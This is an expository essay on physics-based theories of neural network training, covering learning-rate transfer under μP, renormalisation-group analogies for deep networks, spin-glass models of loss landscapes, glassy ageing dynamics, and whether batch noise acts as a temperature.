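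Adam, a widely used training algorithm, moves each weight by about the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. A unit with N inputs starts with random weights of about 1/√N, whose contributions partly cancel and sum to order 1. The changes from training tend to push that sum in the same direction, so they add up to about Nη. A learning rate that suits hidden layers 256 units wide would therefore be 16 times too large for layers 4,096 units wide.

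To study infinitely wide networks, Greg Yang and colleagues wrote each learning rate as a constant times a power of the width and asked which powers keep training stable without making it trivial. Every such choice leads to either a lazy limit or a rich one. The choice that leads to the rich limit is called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. In 2022 they trained transformers of different widths on text from Wikipedia. Under the usual settings, the best learning rate fell as width increased, but under μP it stayed nearly constant. Engineers can therefore tune the learning-rate constant on a narrow model and use it for a wide one.

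Researchers can test learning-rate transfer at any size they can train, and it works better than the theory predicts. Simon and colleagues point out that the theory describes the limit of infinite width, whereas the widths of real models are far smaller than the sizes of their datasets. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate settles quickly as width grows, which the limit does not guarantee. Work from 2024 and 2025 suggests that a few statistics of the network settle quickly and largely determine the best learning rate. Researchers have also extended the method to depth, but there are two candidate limits for very deep networks, and it isn't yet clear which matters more.

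### A mechanics of learning?

Simon and colleagues see these results as the beginnings of a theory they call learning mechanics. They compare gradients with forces and training with motion, but none of the results above has that comparison as a premise. They want the theory to have seven qualities:

- It should be fundamental, starting from the training procedure itself.
- It should be mathematical and make unambiguous quantitative statements.
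- It should be predictive, with claims that simple experiments can confirm.
- It should be comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights together.
- It should be intuitive.
- It should be useful to engineers.
- It should be humble, meaning explicit about where it stops working.

Existing results have only some of these qualities. Signal propagation theory is fundamental and predictive but covers only the start of training. Learning-rate transfer is useful but doesn't predict what a network will learn.

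Some predictions now hold for realistic networks during training, and a simple model explains one of them. For a loss of ½hθ², where h is the curvature, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh, so the steps grow without limit when h is above 2/η. When researchers train ordinary networks on all the data at once, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays there. The simple model gives the threshold but wrongly predicts that training diverges above it. A more detailed calculation shows that the growing oscillations push the network towards regions of lower curvature, and a 2025 theory of full-batch training based on this effect closely reproduces the path the weights take. With small random batches, Huang and Deng report, the curvature usually settles at a lower value, and the theory for that case is less complete.

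There is also evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it a little further on a new task) is nearly lazy. If so, the tangent kernel may describe that stage well even though it describes the original training poorly. No general theory yet covers networks that are non-linear in both their inputs and their weights. The solvable examples mostly assume Gaussian inputs or a target with a very simple structure, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated.

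### Why can a false idealisation explain anything?

No network is infinitely wide, so it may seem odd that a theory of infinite networks could explain why a real one fails to train. Philosophers have discussed the same puzzle in physics. In 2014 Robert Batterman and Collin Rice considered a model of a fluid in which identical particles hop between the points of a grid. Real fluids are nothing like this, yet the model reproduces their large-scale flow. According to Batterman and Rice, the explanation is a demonstration that most details make no difference, so that the model and the fluids fall into one class with the same large-scale behaviour. They call this a minimal model explanation, and they deny that it depends on the model sharing the relevant features with real fluids.

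Marc Lange replied in 2015 that belonging to the same class is itself a shared feature, so the account risks becoming the one it rejects. He also objected that the account doesn't preserve the direction of explanation. If the grid model explains the fluid because both belong to a class, the fluid should explain the grid model equally well, and nobody thinks it does.

Lange's first objection seems right for neural networks. The recursion for q applies to a real network because both the model and the network add up many independent random terms with a known variance, a shared feature that a programmer can ensure. But Batterman and Rice are right that shared features are not enough, and that we also need a reason to think the differences don't matter. Solvable models vary greatly in whether they supply one. For signals in wide networks, the central limit theorem shows that the exact distribution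 of the weights doesn't matter, and we can calculate the error at a given width. For the perceptron, Barbier and colleagues proved that the distribution of the input numbers doesn't matter either. They did not prove the same about whether those numbers are independent, which could clearly matter for photographs.

Many theorists go further and assume that practical networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, as a weather simulation on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has made it precise or proved it. It implies that finite size generally reduces the compute a network needs but makes it perform worse. They say that finding a general benefit of finite size that could not be obtained in any other way would refute the hypothesis.

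## Do the layers of a deep network carry out renormalisation?

A network that recognises cats takes in a large grid of pixel values and returns a single label, losing detail along the way. The renormalisation group (RG) also discards detail in steps, and several physicists have suggested that the layers of a network do the same thing. In 2013 Cédric Bény compared depth in a network with scale in physics, and turned an RG method for quantum systems into a learning algorithm. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, derived an exact correspondence between one kind of deep network and one kind of RG. Physicists use RG theory to work out which details of a magnet matter at large scale. If layers carry out RG steps, engineers might be able to use the same theory to work out which features of their data matter, and which weights.

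### An RG step by hand

In one dimension the Ising model is a chain of spins, each interacting with its two neighbours. Let K be the coupling divided by the temperature, so that a large K means a cold chain. One RG step removes every second spin. If the removed spin sits between spins a and b, summing over its two possible values gives

exp(K(a + b)) + exp(−K(a + b)) = 2 cosh(K(a + b))

This is 2 cosh 2K if a and b agree and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling K′ between a and b would favour agreement by a factor of exp(2K′), so it has the same effect as the missing spin if exp(2K′) = cosh 2K. A little algebra turns this into

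tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

If K starts at 1, it becomes about 0.66 after one step, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. The correlation between two spins r sites apart in the chain is (tanh K)ʳ, so the formula preserves the correlation between the surviving spins exactly, although they are now nearest neighbours.

Renormalising the chain leaves only K = 0 and infinite K unchanged. Repeated steps take every other value of K towards 0, where the spins are independent, which is why a one-dimensional magnet has no magnetic phase above absolute zero. In two dimensions, there is another fixed point at the critical temperature, about 2.27 for J = 1. This fixed point is unstable, so repeated steps take a slightly warmer magnet towards infinite temperature and a slightly colder one towards zero.

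Besides averaging, RG needs a rule for what to discard, which here protects correlations at long distance, and a description that keeps the same form, so that the step can be repeated. The resulting flow and its fixed points show which details matter. Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick give an example in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), using hypothetical images whose energy function has a coefficient y₀ for the square of the brightness, y₁ for the square of its gradient, y₂ for the square of its second derivative, and so on. Replacing each block of b × b pixels with one suitably rescaled pixel multiplies yᵢ by b²⁻²ⁱ. With b = 2, each step makes y₀ four times larger, leaves y₁ unchanged and divides y₂ by four. After five steps y₂ has shrunk about a thousandfold, and someone who cares only about the large-scale look of the images can ignore it. Physicists call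 a quantity that grows under the flow relevant and one that shrinks irrelevant.

### Where the exactness comes from

Mehta and Schwab's mapping concerns restricted Boltzmann machines. Such a machine has a layer of visible units v, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units h. Each unit is +1 or −1, and connections run only between the layers. The machine gives every joint state a probability

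p(v, h) = exp(−E(v, h))/Z

where E depends on the weights and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training uses no labels. It adjusts the weights until the visible units, considered alone, have the same distribution as the data. Engineers used to build deep networks by stacking these machines, with the hidden layer of one supplying the data for the next. Most current networks work differently.

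On the physics side is a method that Leo Kadanoff and colleagues developed in the 1970s, called variational RG. Suppose the original spins v have the energy function H(v). The physicist introduces a smaller set of new spins h and a function C(v, h) that couples them to the old ones. The new energy function H′ then follows from

exp(−H′(h)) = Σ_v exp(C(v, h) − H(v))

For an exact step, C must also satisfy

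Σ_h exp(C(v, h)) = 1 for every v

This second equation, the trace condition, makes exp(C) the probability of h given v, so adding the new spins leaves the distribution of the old ones unchanged.

Mehta and Schwab connect the two sides by setting

C(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h)

Substituting this into the equation for H′ cancels H(v) and leaves Σ_v exp(−E(v, h)) on the right-hand side. Apart from the constant Z, this is the distribution of the machine's hidden units. The RG energy function is therefore identical to the machine's.

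This equality is exact because of how C is defined. It would hold for a machine with random weights, or for one trained on photographs of faces and paired with the energy function of a magnet. Mehta and Schwab themselves note that it does not depend on the form of E and applies to any Boltzmann machine. In *Towards quantifying information flows*, Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021) call it a structural analogy that holds for any hierarchical probabilistic model and cannot explain how networks learn.

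The trace condition has more content, because with this choice of C it holds exactly when the machine reproduces the distribution of the data. A perfectly trained machine therefore corresponds to an exact step of variational RG, but this doesn't determine what the hidden units retain. For example, a chain with K = 1, closed into a ring, can be modelled by a machine with one hidden unit between each pair of neighbouring visible units, where every connection favours agreement with a strength of 1.344. Summing over the hidden units is the same calculation as removing every second spin. It gives a coupling of exactly 1 between the visible units, so the machine models the data perfectly and the trace condition holds. Summing over the visible units also gives a coupling of 1 between the hidden units. A hundred such layers would leave the coupling at 1, whereas four RG steps reduce it to 0.01.

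This machine has as many hidden units as visible ones, so it compresses nothing, but the equations of the mapping don't require compression. For the chain, Mehta and Schwab did construct a network whose layers remove every second spin. They chose its weights by hand, so it shows that a network can carry out renormalisation, but not that training produces one that does.

### The argument over a counterexample

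In the first version of their paper, Lin and Tegmark objected that the mapping relied on preserving the free energy. The free energy, −ln Z, is a single number that very different distributions can share. As an example, they added a term to the energy of the visible spins and adjusted a constant to keep Z the same, which gave the correct free energy but the wrong distribution of the visible spins.

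Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on “Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?”*, agreed about the free energy and noted that Kadanoff's group had given a similar warning decades earlier. But their mapping uses the trace condition, which is stronger, and the counterexample violates it. They said the 2014 paper had presented the two conditions as equivalent because of a typographical error. The reply is correct, and the counterexample does not refute the mapping.

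The reply is weaker when the solution is approximate, as it nearly always is in practice. In that case, variational RG picks the C that brings the free energies closest together, while training a Boltzmann machine reduces a measure of the difference between whole distributions. Mehta and Schwab acknowledged in 2014 that these are distinct approximations. The two procedures are therefore guaranteed to agree only at a perfect solution, which neither usually reaches.

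*Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) gives a later counterexample that is harder to answer. It multiplies the separate distributions of v and h, which makes the two sets of spins independent. The product satisfies the equations that Mehta and Schwab used to identify the machine with RG, but the hidden spins carry no information about the visible ones, so the step would not count as coarse-graining. The product can also satisfy the trace condition, since exp(C) is then the probability of h, which sums to 1. A restricted machine could not produce this example for a magnet, because if its hidden units had no influence on its visible units, the visible units would be independent of one another. A Boltzmann machine with connections between visible units could, and the mapping is supposed to cover such machines too.

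Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick also object that RG needs someone to specify in advance which features matter. To predict whether a liquid will burn a person's finger, one needs to know almost nothing about its 10²³ or so particles except the temperature, but the temperature would be useless for a question about the short-range arrangement of the molecules. They conclude that RG is more like supervised learning, in which labels determine what is relevant, than like the unsupervised training of Boltzmann machines. In their reply, Schwab and Mehta explicitly leave aside the paper's other claims about RG.

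I find this objection more serious than the one about free energy. Training rewards a Boltzmann machine for reproducing the whole distribution, including the short-range correlations that an RG step would discard. In 2018 Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel supplied the missing rule by training a network to keep the information that a block of spins carries about its distant surroundings. Their network does recover RG-like variables, but it does so because its training objective favours them.

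### Networks trained on magnets

Even if the mapping guarantees little, trained networks might still carry out RG. Researchers can check this on the Ising model, whose RG behaviour is well known.

Mehta and Schwab trained a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines on simulated states of a 40 × 40 magnet slightly above its critical temperature. The layers had 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units. After training, each hidden unit depended mainly on a compact block of spins, and the blocks grew larger from layer to layer, as they do in renormalisation. The network was not given any information about which spins were neighbours. But Mehta and Schwab had added a training penalty that pushed most weights to zero, to prevent every unit from connecting to every other. Compact blocks would be a natural result of having few connections and data in which nearby spins are the most strongly correlated, whether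 or not the network was carrying out renormalisation. They also did not calculate the couplings between hidden units, which would have shown whether there was a renormalisation-group flow.

Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018), in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, looked for a flow directly. They trained single machines on 10 × 10 magnets at 25 temperatures from 0 to 6. They then gave a trained machine a new state, computed the hidden units from it, computed a new visible state from the hidden units, and repeated this up to 1,000 times. A second network, trained on labelled examples, estimated the temperature at each stage.

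With 64 hidden units, the temperature moved to the critical value and stayed there. It arrived within several cycles when it started at 0 and in about 50 when it started at 6. In RG, by contrast, the flow moves away from the critical point. Extending the range of training temperatures to infinity made little difference, so the result was not simply their average. Leaving out the two training temperatures closest to the critical one did not change the final temperature either. Iso and colleagues conjecture that critical states attract the flow because they contain clusters of every size, and so combine the features of all the other temperatures.

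The behaviour depended on the machine and its training, though. With 225 hidden units, more than the 100 visible ones, the temperature passed the critical value and kept rising. A machine trained only on hot magnets drove the temperature up, and one trained only on magnets at temperature 0 drove it down. An RG flow for the Ising model does not depend on such choices. The cycle also returns as many spins as it started with, so it has no obvious coarse-graining.

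de Mello Koch and colleagues repeated this experiment and also measured correlations within the states that the flow produced. In a second experiment they stacked machines so that each layer had a quarter as many units as the one before, which matches an RG step that averages 2 × 2 blocks. They compared the results with a critical magnet and with block averaging.

| Measurement | Critical magnet or block averaging | Trained machines |
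|---|---|---|
| Correlation between spins a distance r apart | Falls as r^(−1/4) | Agrees |
| Correlation between local energies a distance r apart | Falls as r^(−2) | No stable exponent |
| Visible spins that correlate with one hidden unit | One compact patch | Compact patches, sometimes several |
| Temperature after successive steps or layers | About 2.3, 4.8 and 11 | Jumps to a high value, then stops rising |

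The local energy at a site measures how well its spin agrees with its four neighbours. Between distances of 1 and 4, the correlation between spins falls only to 71% of its value, while the correlation between local energies falls to 6%, so the energy correlation is much more sensitive to short-range structure. The small lattice does not explain why the machines get the energy exponent wrong, because ordinary simulations of magnets of the same size gave the right exponent to within a few per cent. Both exponents belong to the RG fixed point, so a flow that had really reached it would reproduce both. The machines generate states that resemble a critical magnet at large scale, and a network trained to estimate temperatures will assign one to any picture, including one that is not a typical state of a magnet.

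The temperatures are stronger evidence against the idea that each layer is an RG step. When de Mello Koch and colleagues fed the stack with magnets at a temperature of 2, below the critical value, it produced the same jump to a high temperature, although RG should make such magnets colder. When the input had a temperature of 2.7, the third layer came out cooler than the second, although RG should keep heating it. De Mello Koch and colleagues still regard the compact patches as a promising sign that stacked machines carry out some form of coarse-graining. That is a reasonable reading, but the couplings do not follow the RG flow.

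### A curve with the same shape

Erdmenger and colleagues describe the likeness between RG on a lattice and certain network designs as superficial, and they set out to measure how far it goes. They used relative entropy,

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and grows as q becomes a worse substitute for p. For the magnet, p was the original distribution of spins and q the distribution after some number of RG steps. For the network, p described the input layer and q a deeper one. In both systems, D rose quickly and then levelled off.

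This agreement is weak evidence, because any process that gradually erases correlations could produce a curve that rises and then levels off. For the chain with K = 1, their formula gives a relative entropy of 0.24 per original spin after one step, 0.31 after two and 0.33 after three, where it levels off. This final value is the relative entropy between the original chain and a set of independent spins.

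The measurement also did not reveal critical points, which are what physicists most want from RG. D did not change noticeably as the two-dimensional magnet passed through its critical point, or at the networks' critical point, the boundary between order and chaos that governs how deep a signal can travel. The networks in this comparison had random weights, so the result does not show what layers do after training.

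### Using RG to calculate what a network learns

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick say that whether a procedure counts as renormalisation is a matter of semantics. For them, the open question is whether ideas such as fixed points lead to concrete insight into learning algorithms. Some recent work tries to answer this by applying the renormalisation group to the functions that networks learn, without assuming that the layers carry out renormalisation.

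Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, consider a wide network trained many times on the same task, with different random noise each time. Each run ends with a slightly different function, so training produces a distribution over functions. They assume that training adds noise of fixed strength κ at every step and penalises large weights. Under these conditions, the weights settle into a Boltzmann distribution, so κ is a genuine temperature for training, whereas the noise from random batches may not be.

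They write the learned function as a sum of components, or modes, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The infinitely wide network has a typical variance λₖ for each mode before it sees any data, and they assume that this falls as a power of k, as it does for many real datasets:

λₖ = k^−(1+α)

After training on P examples, the network has on average learned a fraction

λₖ/(λₖ + κ/P)

of mode k in the target. It learns the low modes almost completely and the high ones hardly at all, and the fraction passes one half at k = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)). With α = 0.2 and κ = 4, a thousand examples are enough to learn about 100 modes, and 500 examples about 56.

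This supplies what the comparison between layers and RG steps lacked. The rule is to discard the highest modes, which the network can't learn from the data it has. The theorist averages over a thin slice of them, rescales the numbering of the rest and repeats, which produces a flow of the theory's parameters. The theorist does all this on paper, and no layer has to do anything similar.

The calculation becomes useful when the network is not infinitely wide. Finite width, or a change in the loss function, adds an interaction of strength U between modes. Physicists call this interaction relevant because U grows as the flow moves towards the low modes. But a network with more data can learn more modes, which leaves fewer to remove, so U grows less. The calculation therefore predicts a form of universality, in which two networks with different values of U behave more alike as the number of examples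 increases, and both approach the behaviour of the infinitely wide network.

In ordinary RG, an interaction near a fixed point grows or shrinks with a single exponent. This does not hold for a network, because its modes are discrete and their interactions lack a conservation law that holds in uniform materials. Different effects of the same interaction therefore grow at different rates, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues had to replace the single exponent with a range, which they call a scaling interval. They also point out that scale has no standard definition for data or for networks. In a magnet, scale is distance, but for a network the theorist has to choose a definition.

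They tested the theory in simulations with α = 0.2. It predicted the average error and the variance for each mode more accurately than the theory of infinitely wide networks or a simple first-order correction to it. The largest remaining errors were at intermediate modes, near the boundary between those the network can learn and those it can't. In a second test, they halved the number of examples from 1,000 to 500, which increased the error. They then used the RG equations to choose new values of κ and U that should cancel this increase, and in the simulation the errors on the modes the two systems shared matched again.

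Engineers would rather know how to adjust a network's settings as it gets wider. Peraza Coppola and colleagues describe their own test as artificial. It depended on strong regularisation, meaning that noise and the penalty on large weights kept the network from fitting its data closely. The same equations give corrections to scaling laws, but the researchers have not yet compared these with measurements on real-world networks. Their approximation ignores chance differences between training sets, so it predicts the same error on training examples as on new ones and can't yet describe overfitting.

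## Does a network in training behave like a glass?

Peraza Coppola and colleagues assumed a form of training noise that gives a network a true temperature. An older comparison starts from the loss. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, training small networks was unreliable because it could end in a poor local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss although much better weights exist elsewhere. Researchers later noticed that large networks trained from different random starting points perform almost equally well. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to explain this by rewriting the loss of a network as the energy of a spin glass, with the weights as spins. Their derivation makes assumptions about ordinary networks that other researchers have been able to check.

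### From a loss to a spin glass

The derivation begins with an exact rewriting. A ReLU unit either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero, so the output of a network is a sum over all the paths that lead from an input to the output. With three layers of weights, it is

Y = Σ X A w⁽¹⁾ w⁽²⁾ w⁽³⁾

where X is the input at the start of a path and the w's are the weights along it. A is 1 if every unit on the path is active and 0 otherwise. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 88,500 weights and 7.84 million paths.

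A series of assumptions then turns the loss, apart from constants, into

E = (1/Λ) Σ Xᵢⱼₖ wᵢ wⱼ wₖ

where i, j and k each run from 1 to Λ, and the X's are independent random numbers. This is the energy of a spherical spin glass, in which the spins interact in threes and can take any values whose mean square is 1.

| Assumption | In a real network |
|---|---|
| Every path has its own independent, normally distributed input | False: all paths from one input share its value |
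| Every path is active with the same probability, independently of the data | False: the data and weights determine which units are active |
| A few distinct weights would do almost as well as the full set | Partly true, but not to the extent that the derivation needs |
| These weights are spread evenly over the connections | An idealisation, which gets worse as the spread becomes less even |
| The mean square of the weights is fixed | Roughly what a common penalty on large weights does |

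In the example, the first assumption replaces 784 input values with 7.84 million independent ones. The third assumption is also very strong. Λ is the cube root of the number of paths, so the spin glass has about 199 spins in place of 88,500 weights, which treats 99.8% of the weights as redundant. Choromanska and colleagues cite evidence for redundancy of up to 95%.

The derivation also removes the labels from the loss. For one of its two loss functions, Choromanska and colleagues set the size of the label equal to the largest output the network can produce. The gap between label and output then never changes sign, so the error is a constant plus or minus the output. Kawaguchi (2016) points out in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that the resulting loss is the same whatever the labels are and no longer contains the non-linear function. The model is therefore a poor way to examine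 the rival view, described in *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016), that networks are easy to train because of particular properties of their data.

Choromanska and colleagues called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic". The same year, in *Open Problem*, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) asked whether some of them could be dropped. By then they had listed seven assumptions and, according to Kawaguchi, described the independence of the inputs and of the paths as unrealistic.

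### Why poor minima should be rare

The spin glass was attractive because mathematicians had already counted its stationary points, where the slope is zero in every direction. Some are local minima, and most of the others are saddle points, from which some directions lead downhill. For three layers of weights and large Λ, all the stationary points with only a few downhill directions have energies between about −1.657Λ, the lowest possible, and −1.633Λ. Nearly every local minimum therefore has an energy within 1.5% of the lowest, whereas a random setting of the weights has an energy near zero. There are also a great many local minima, about half a million for Λ = 1,000 according to the leading term of the formula.

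On this account, gradient descent easily passes the high saddle points and stops near the top of the band. Finding the lowest minimum would take exponentially long, and Choromanska and colleagues argue that it would not be worthwhile anyway, because the lowest training loss often comes with overfitting.

They trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on small images of handwritten digits. The final losses varied less from run to run in larger networks, as they do in simulated spin glasses. This is weak support for the analogy, because many systems vary less as they grow, and because the researchers first rescaled the losses with a formula fitted to the same experiments. The networks also had only one hidden layer, and so two layers of weights, which corresponds to a spin glass whose spins interact in pairs. On the sphere, the energy of that spin glass has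 only one pair of minima, both the lowest possible, so there is no band of slightly worse minima in which training could stop.

### What happens when the assumptions change

Kawaguchi dropped five of the seven assumptions and weakened the other two, but kept the idea that paths are active at random. Averaging over the paths then makes the network linear. Kawaguchi proved that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of a linear network's squared error is a global minimum. This conclusion is stronger and needs fewer assumptions, but it depends on averaging away the non-linearity. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) proves that, under weak assumptions, non-linear networks have poor local minima. Even so, training may rarely find them.

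Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, tested the assumption about paths, which implies that every unit is active for about the same fraction of the data. In networks trained on handwritten digits, that fraction varied widely from unit to unit. In most of their tests, the share of units active for a given input varied much less, so the assumption is less wrong about differences between inputs than about differences between units.

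They also repeated the derivation for other non-linear functions and found the same bands of stationary points, so the result isn't specific to ReLUs. But the choice of function can greatly affect training in practice, and a model that gives the same answer for every function leaves out something important.

Real networks also differ from spin glasses in curvature. In a spin glass, the curvatures of the landscape in different directions follow a smooth, semicircular distribution. Baskerville and colleagues cite measurements on real networks that show a few very large curvatures and a great many close to zero. Some of the mathematics of random matrices may still apply on a finer scale. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (Baskerville, 2023) reports that the spacing between neighbouring curvatures in real networks does follow the statistics of random matrices.

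### Ageing

Physicists can also test the comparison without a derivation, by measuring whether a network moves through its landscape as a glass does. When a glass-forming material cools suddenly, it keeps relaxing, more and more slowly, without reaching equilibrium. Physicists call this ageing.

To detect it, they let the system run for a waiting time t_w, record its state, and measure how far it moves in a further time t:

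Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/N) Σ [wᵢ(t_w + t) − wᵢ(t_w)]²

In equilibrium, Δ depends only on t. An ageing system takes longer to cover the same distance if the waiting time t_w was longer. In the simplest case, Δ depends only on the ratio t/t_w, so a system ten times as old takes ten times as long.

An ageing spherical spin glass is still moving downhill in energy, and it slows down because fewer and fewer directions lead down and those that remain are nearly flat. It is not trapped in valleys and occasionally climbing out, at least on timescales shorter than the time needed to cross its barriers, which grows exponentially with the number of spins.

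Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, made these measurements on four kinds of network: one with a single layer of 10,000 hidden units, a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network, and an 18-layer network with about 20 million weights. They trained the networks on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and usually kept training long after a network had fitted every training example.

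In all four networks, the loss stayed roughly constant at first, then fell approximately in proportion to the logarithm of time. The networks aged during this descent. Once the loss was close to zero, ageing stopped and the weights drifted about at the bottom of the landscape, except in the largest network, which did not run for long enough to reach this stage. In simulated spin glasses, by contrast, the energy levels off well above its lowest value and ageing continues.

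Baity-Jesi and colleagues conclude that barrier crossing plays no part in training, mainly because crossing large barriers would have taken far longer than the networks needed to reach zero loss. The network with 10,000 hidden units also aged, even though mathematicians had shown that a very similar network has no barriers if its hidden layer is large enough. Ageing in a network is therefore not evidence of a rugged landscape.

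Baity-Jesi and colleagues then reduced that network to 10 hidden units and trained it on photographs. The smaller network had too few weights to fit the data. Its loss levelled off above zero, and its displacement curves looked like those of a glass. They conjectured that a phase transition separates glassy, underparameterised networks from overparameterised ones, but they had only one small network on the glassy side and had not examined the boundary.

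### A comparison with ordinary glass

A structural glass, such as window glass, has particles frozen in a disordered arrangement and shows more characteristic behaviours than a spin glass. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, looked for these behaviours in about ten thousand networks. Most were trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Each had six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights.

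They chose a loss that resembles the energy of particles that repel each other only when they overlap. The loss is zero if the network fits every example with a margin, just as the energy is zero if no particles overlap. The boundary between networks that could reach zero loss and those that could not was at about 0.18 weights per training image, or roughly 10,800 weights. To measure how the weights moved on either side of this boundary, they added random noise with a well-defined temperature to ordinary gradient descent.

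| Behaviour of a structural glass | Underparameterised networks | Overparameterised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation time diverges at a non-zero temperature | No | No |
| Caging: displacement levels off for a time, as if neighbours hemmed each particle in | No | No |
| Ageing at low temperature | Yes | No |
| Separate groups of fast and slow particles, or weights | Yes | For digits, but not for photographs |

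The first row matters most because a diverging relaxation time is the defining property of a glass. In overparameterised networks, the weights took about ten times as long to move a set distance when the temperature dropped tenfold, as they would if they moved randomly and independently. In underparameterised networks, this time stopped growing once the temperature fell below a certain point, because the slope of the loss then moved the weights faster than the noise did.

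The lack of ageing in the overparameterised networks does not contradict the findings of Baity-Jesi and colleagues, because Kerr Winter and Janssen began measuring after an initial period of training, when these networks had already reached the flat regions at zero loss.

Two numerical agreements with the theory of structural glasses may have other explanations. In networks with a penalty on large weights, the fraction of weights still near their earlier values fell as time to the power −0.48, close to the −0.5 predicted by a simple theory of glasses. But the formula that Kerr Winter and Janssen use for high temperatures also gives −0.5 at long times for weights that wander independently. The final value of this fraction varied as temperature to the power −0.48, again close to the theory. The researchers calculated that the penalty alone would produce nearly the same final values, so they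 rejected the glassy interpretation of this second result.

### Bach at the boundary

Hertz and Tyrcha examined the boundary more closely in *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2025). They trained recurrent networks, in which units also receive signals from the previous time step, to predict the next chord in 80 of Bach's chorales, which contain 4,597 chord changes.

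For each depth, Hertz and Tyrcha measured how long networks of different widths w took to reach a given small loss. The time grew roughly in proportion to 1/(w − w_c) as w approached a critical value w_c. With two hidden layers and a target loss of 0.01 bits per note, w_c was about 64, so a network 74 units wide should take about twice as long as one 84 units wide. Spin glasses slow down in a similar way near some of their transitions. The result held for a second set of chorales, and with a different loss function and no batch noise.

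The ageing experiments used networks with two hidden layers, at widths of 30, 68 and 90. At width 30, displacement depended on the ratio of elapsed time to waiting time, as in a class of solvable spin glasses. At widths 68 and 90, this held approximately for short waiting times but failed once the loss was near its minimum. The results come from single runs, but they agree with the earlier study and cover the region it left out.

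The spin glass therefore failed to describe the large networks it was meant to explain. Training a large network does not stop in a band above the lowest loss, although the model implies that it should. Poor local minima do seem to obstruct large networks only rarely, but a more likely reason than the one the model gives is that spare weights provide nearly flat routes to the lowest loss. The comparison was still useful because it led physicists to make two-time measurements. These need none of the seven assumptions, and they showed that training changes at the boundary between underparameterised and overparameterised networks.

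A network with too few weights obviously cannot fit its data, but it is not obvious that learning times should grow as 1/(w − w_c), or that ageing should persist on only one side of the boundary. The boundary's position is not universal. Kerr Winter and Janssen put it at 0.18 weights per image, whereas Hertz and Tyrcha's critical networks had between three and five weights per chord change. Neither study establishes a phase transition in the strict sense, which would require finite-size scaling, with network and dataset growing together. Kerr Winter and Janssen did not have the resources to do this, and Hertz and Tyrcha varied the width while keeping the amount of data fixed.

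### Is batch noise a temperature?

Kerr Winter and Janssen added their own noise because the noise from random batches is unlike thermal noise. Many researchers still treat batch noise as thermal, with a temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, and a short derivation shows why.

Consider one weight, and let c be the variance of its gradient from one training example to another. Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces the variance to c/B. A step with learning rate η multiplies the gradient by η, so it adds a random change with variance η²c/B. If each step counts as an amount of time η, the variance added per unit of time is ηc/B. For a particle in a fluid at temperature T, in suitable units, it is 2T. Setting the two equal gives

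T = ηc/(2B)

Suppose T is the same for every weight and everywhere in the landscape. If ρ is the probability density of the weights, the slope of the loss carries probability downhill at a rate ρ∇L, and the noise spreads it out at a rate T∇ρ. The two flows cancel when ρ ∝ exp(−L/T), which is the Boltzmann distribution. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size should then not change where the weights settle, provided the steps remain small.

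But c is not the same everywhere. If a network fits every example perfectly under a loss like Kerr Winter and Janssen's, every example's gradient is zero, and so is the temperature. Hertz and Tyrcha call the gradient variance divided by batch size "a kind of temperature", and found that it generally rose during training before levelling off. They had to correct their displacements for this before comparing them with those in a glass at constant temperature.

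A deeper problem arises when the gradient variance differs between directions. Suppose the loss curves 100 times more sharply in one direction than in another. At a single temperature, the weights would spread one-tenth as far in the sharper direction. But if the gradient variance is also 100 times larger there, the weights spread equally far in both directions. They then follow the Boltzmann distribution for a round bowl, even though the loss is shaped like a narrow valley.

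Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto argued in 2018 that uneven noise generally has this kind of effect, so training favours low values of some function other than the loss. They also argued that the weights can keep circulating in loops, which cannot happen in thermal equilibrium. The ratio η/B is still a useful measure of how noisy training is, especially for comparing runs of the same network at the same stage. But using it to predict which minimum a network will end up in requires separate evidence that the noise is even enough and that training has lasted long enough to reach equilibrium.

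## When does a sudden change in learning count as a phase transition?

Suppose a language model gets each token (a short piece of text) right with probability 0.80, and its errors are independent. It then gets all 20 tokens of an answer right with probability 0.80²⁰, or about 1%. If a larger model gets each token right with probability 0.95, it gets the whole answer right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A plot of fully correct answers would seem to show a new ability, even though accuracy per token improved only moderately.

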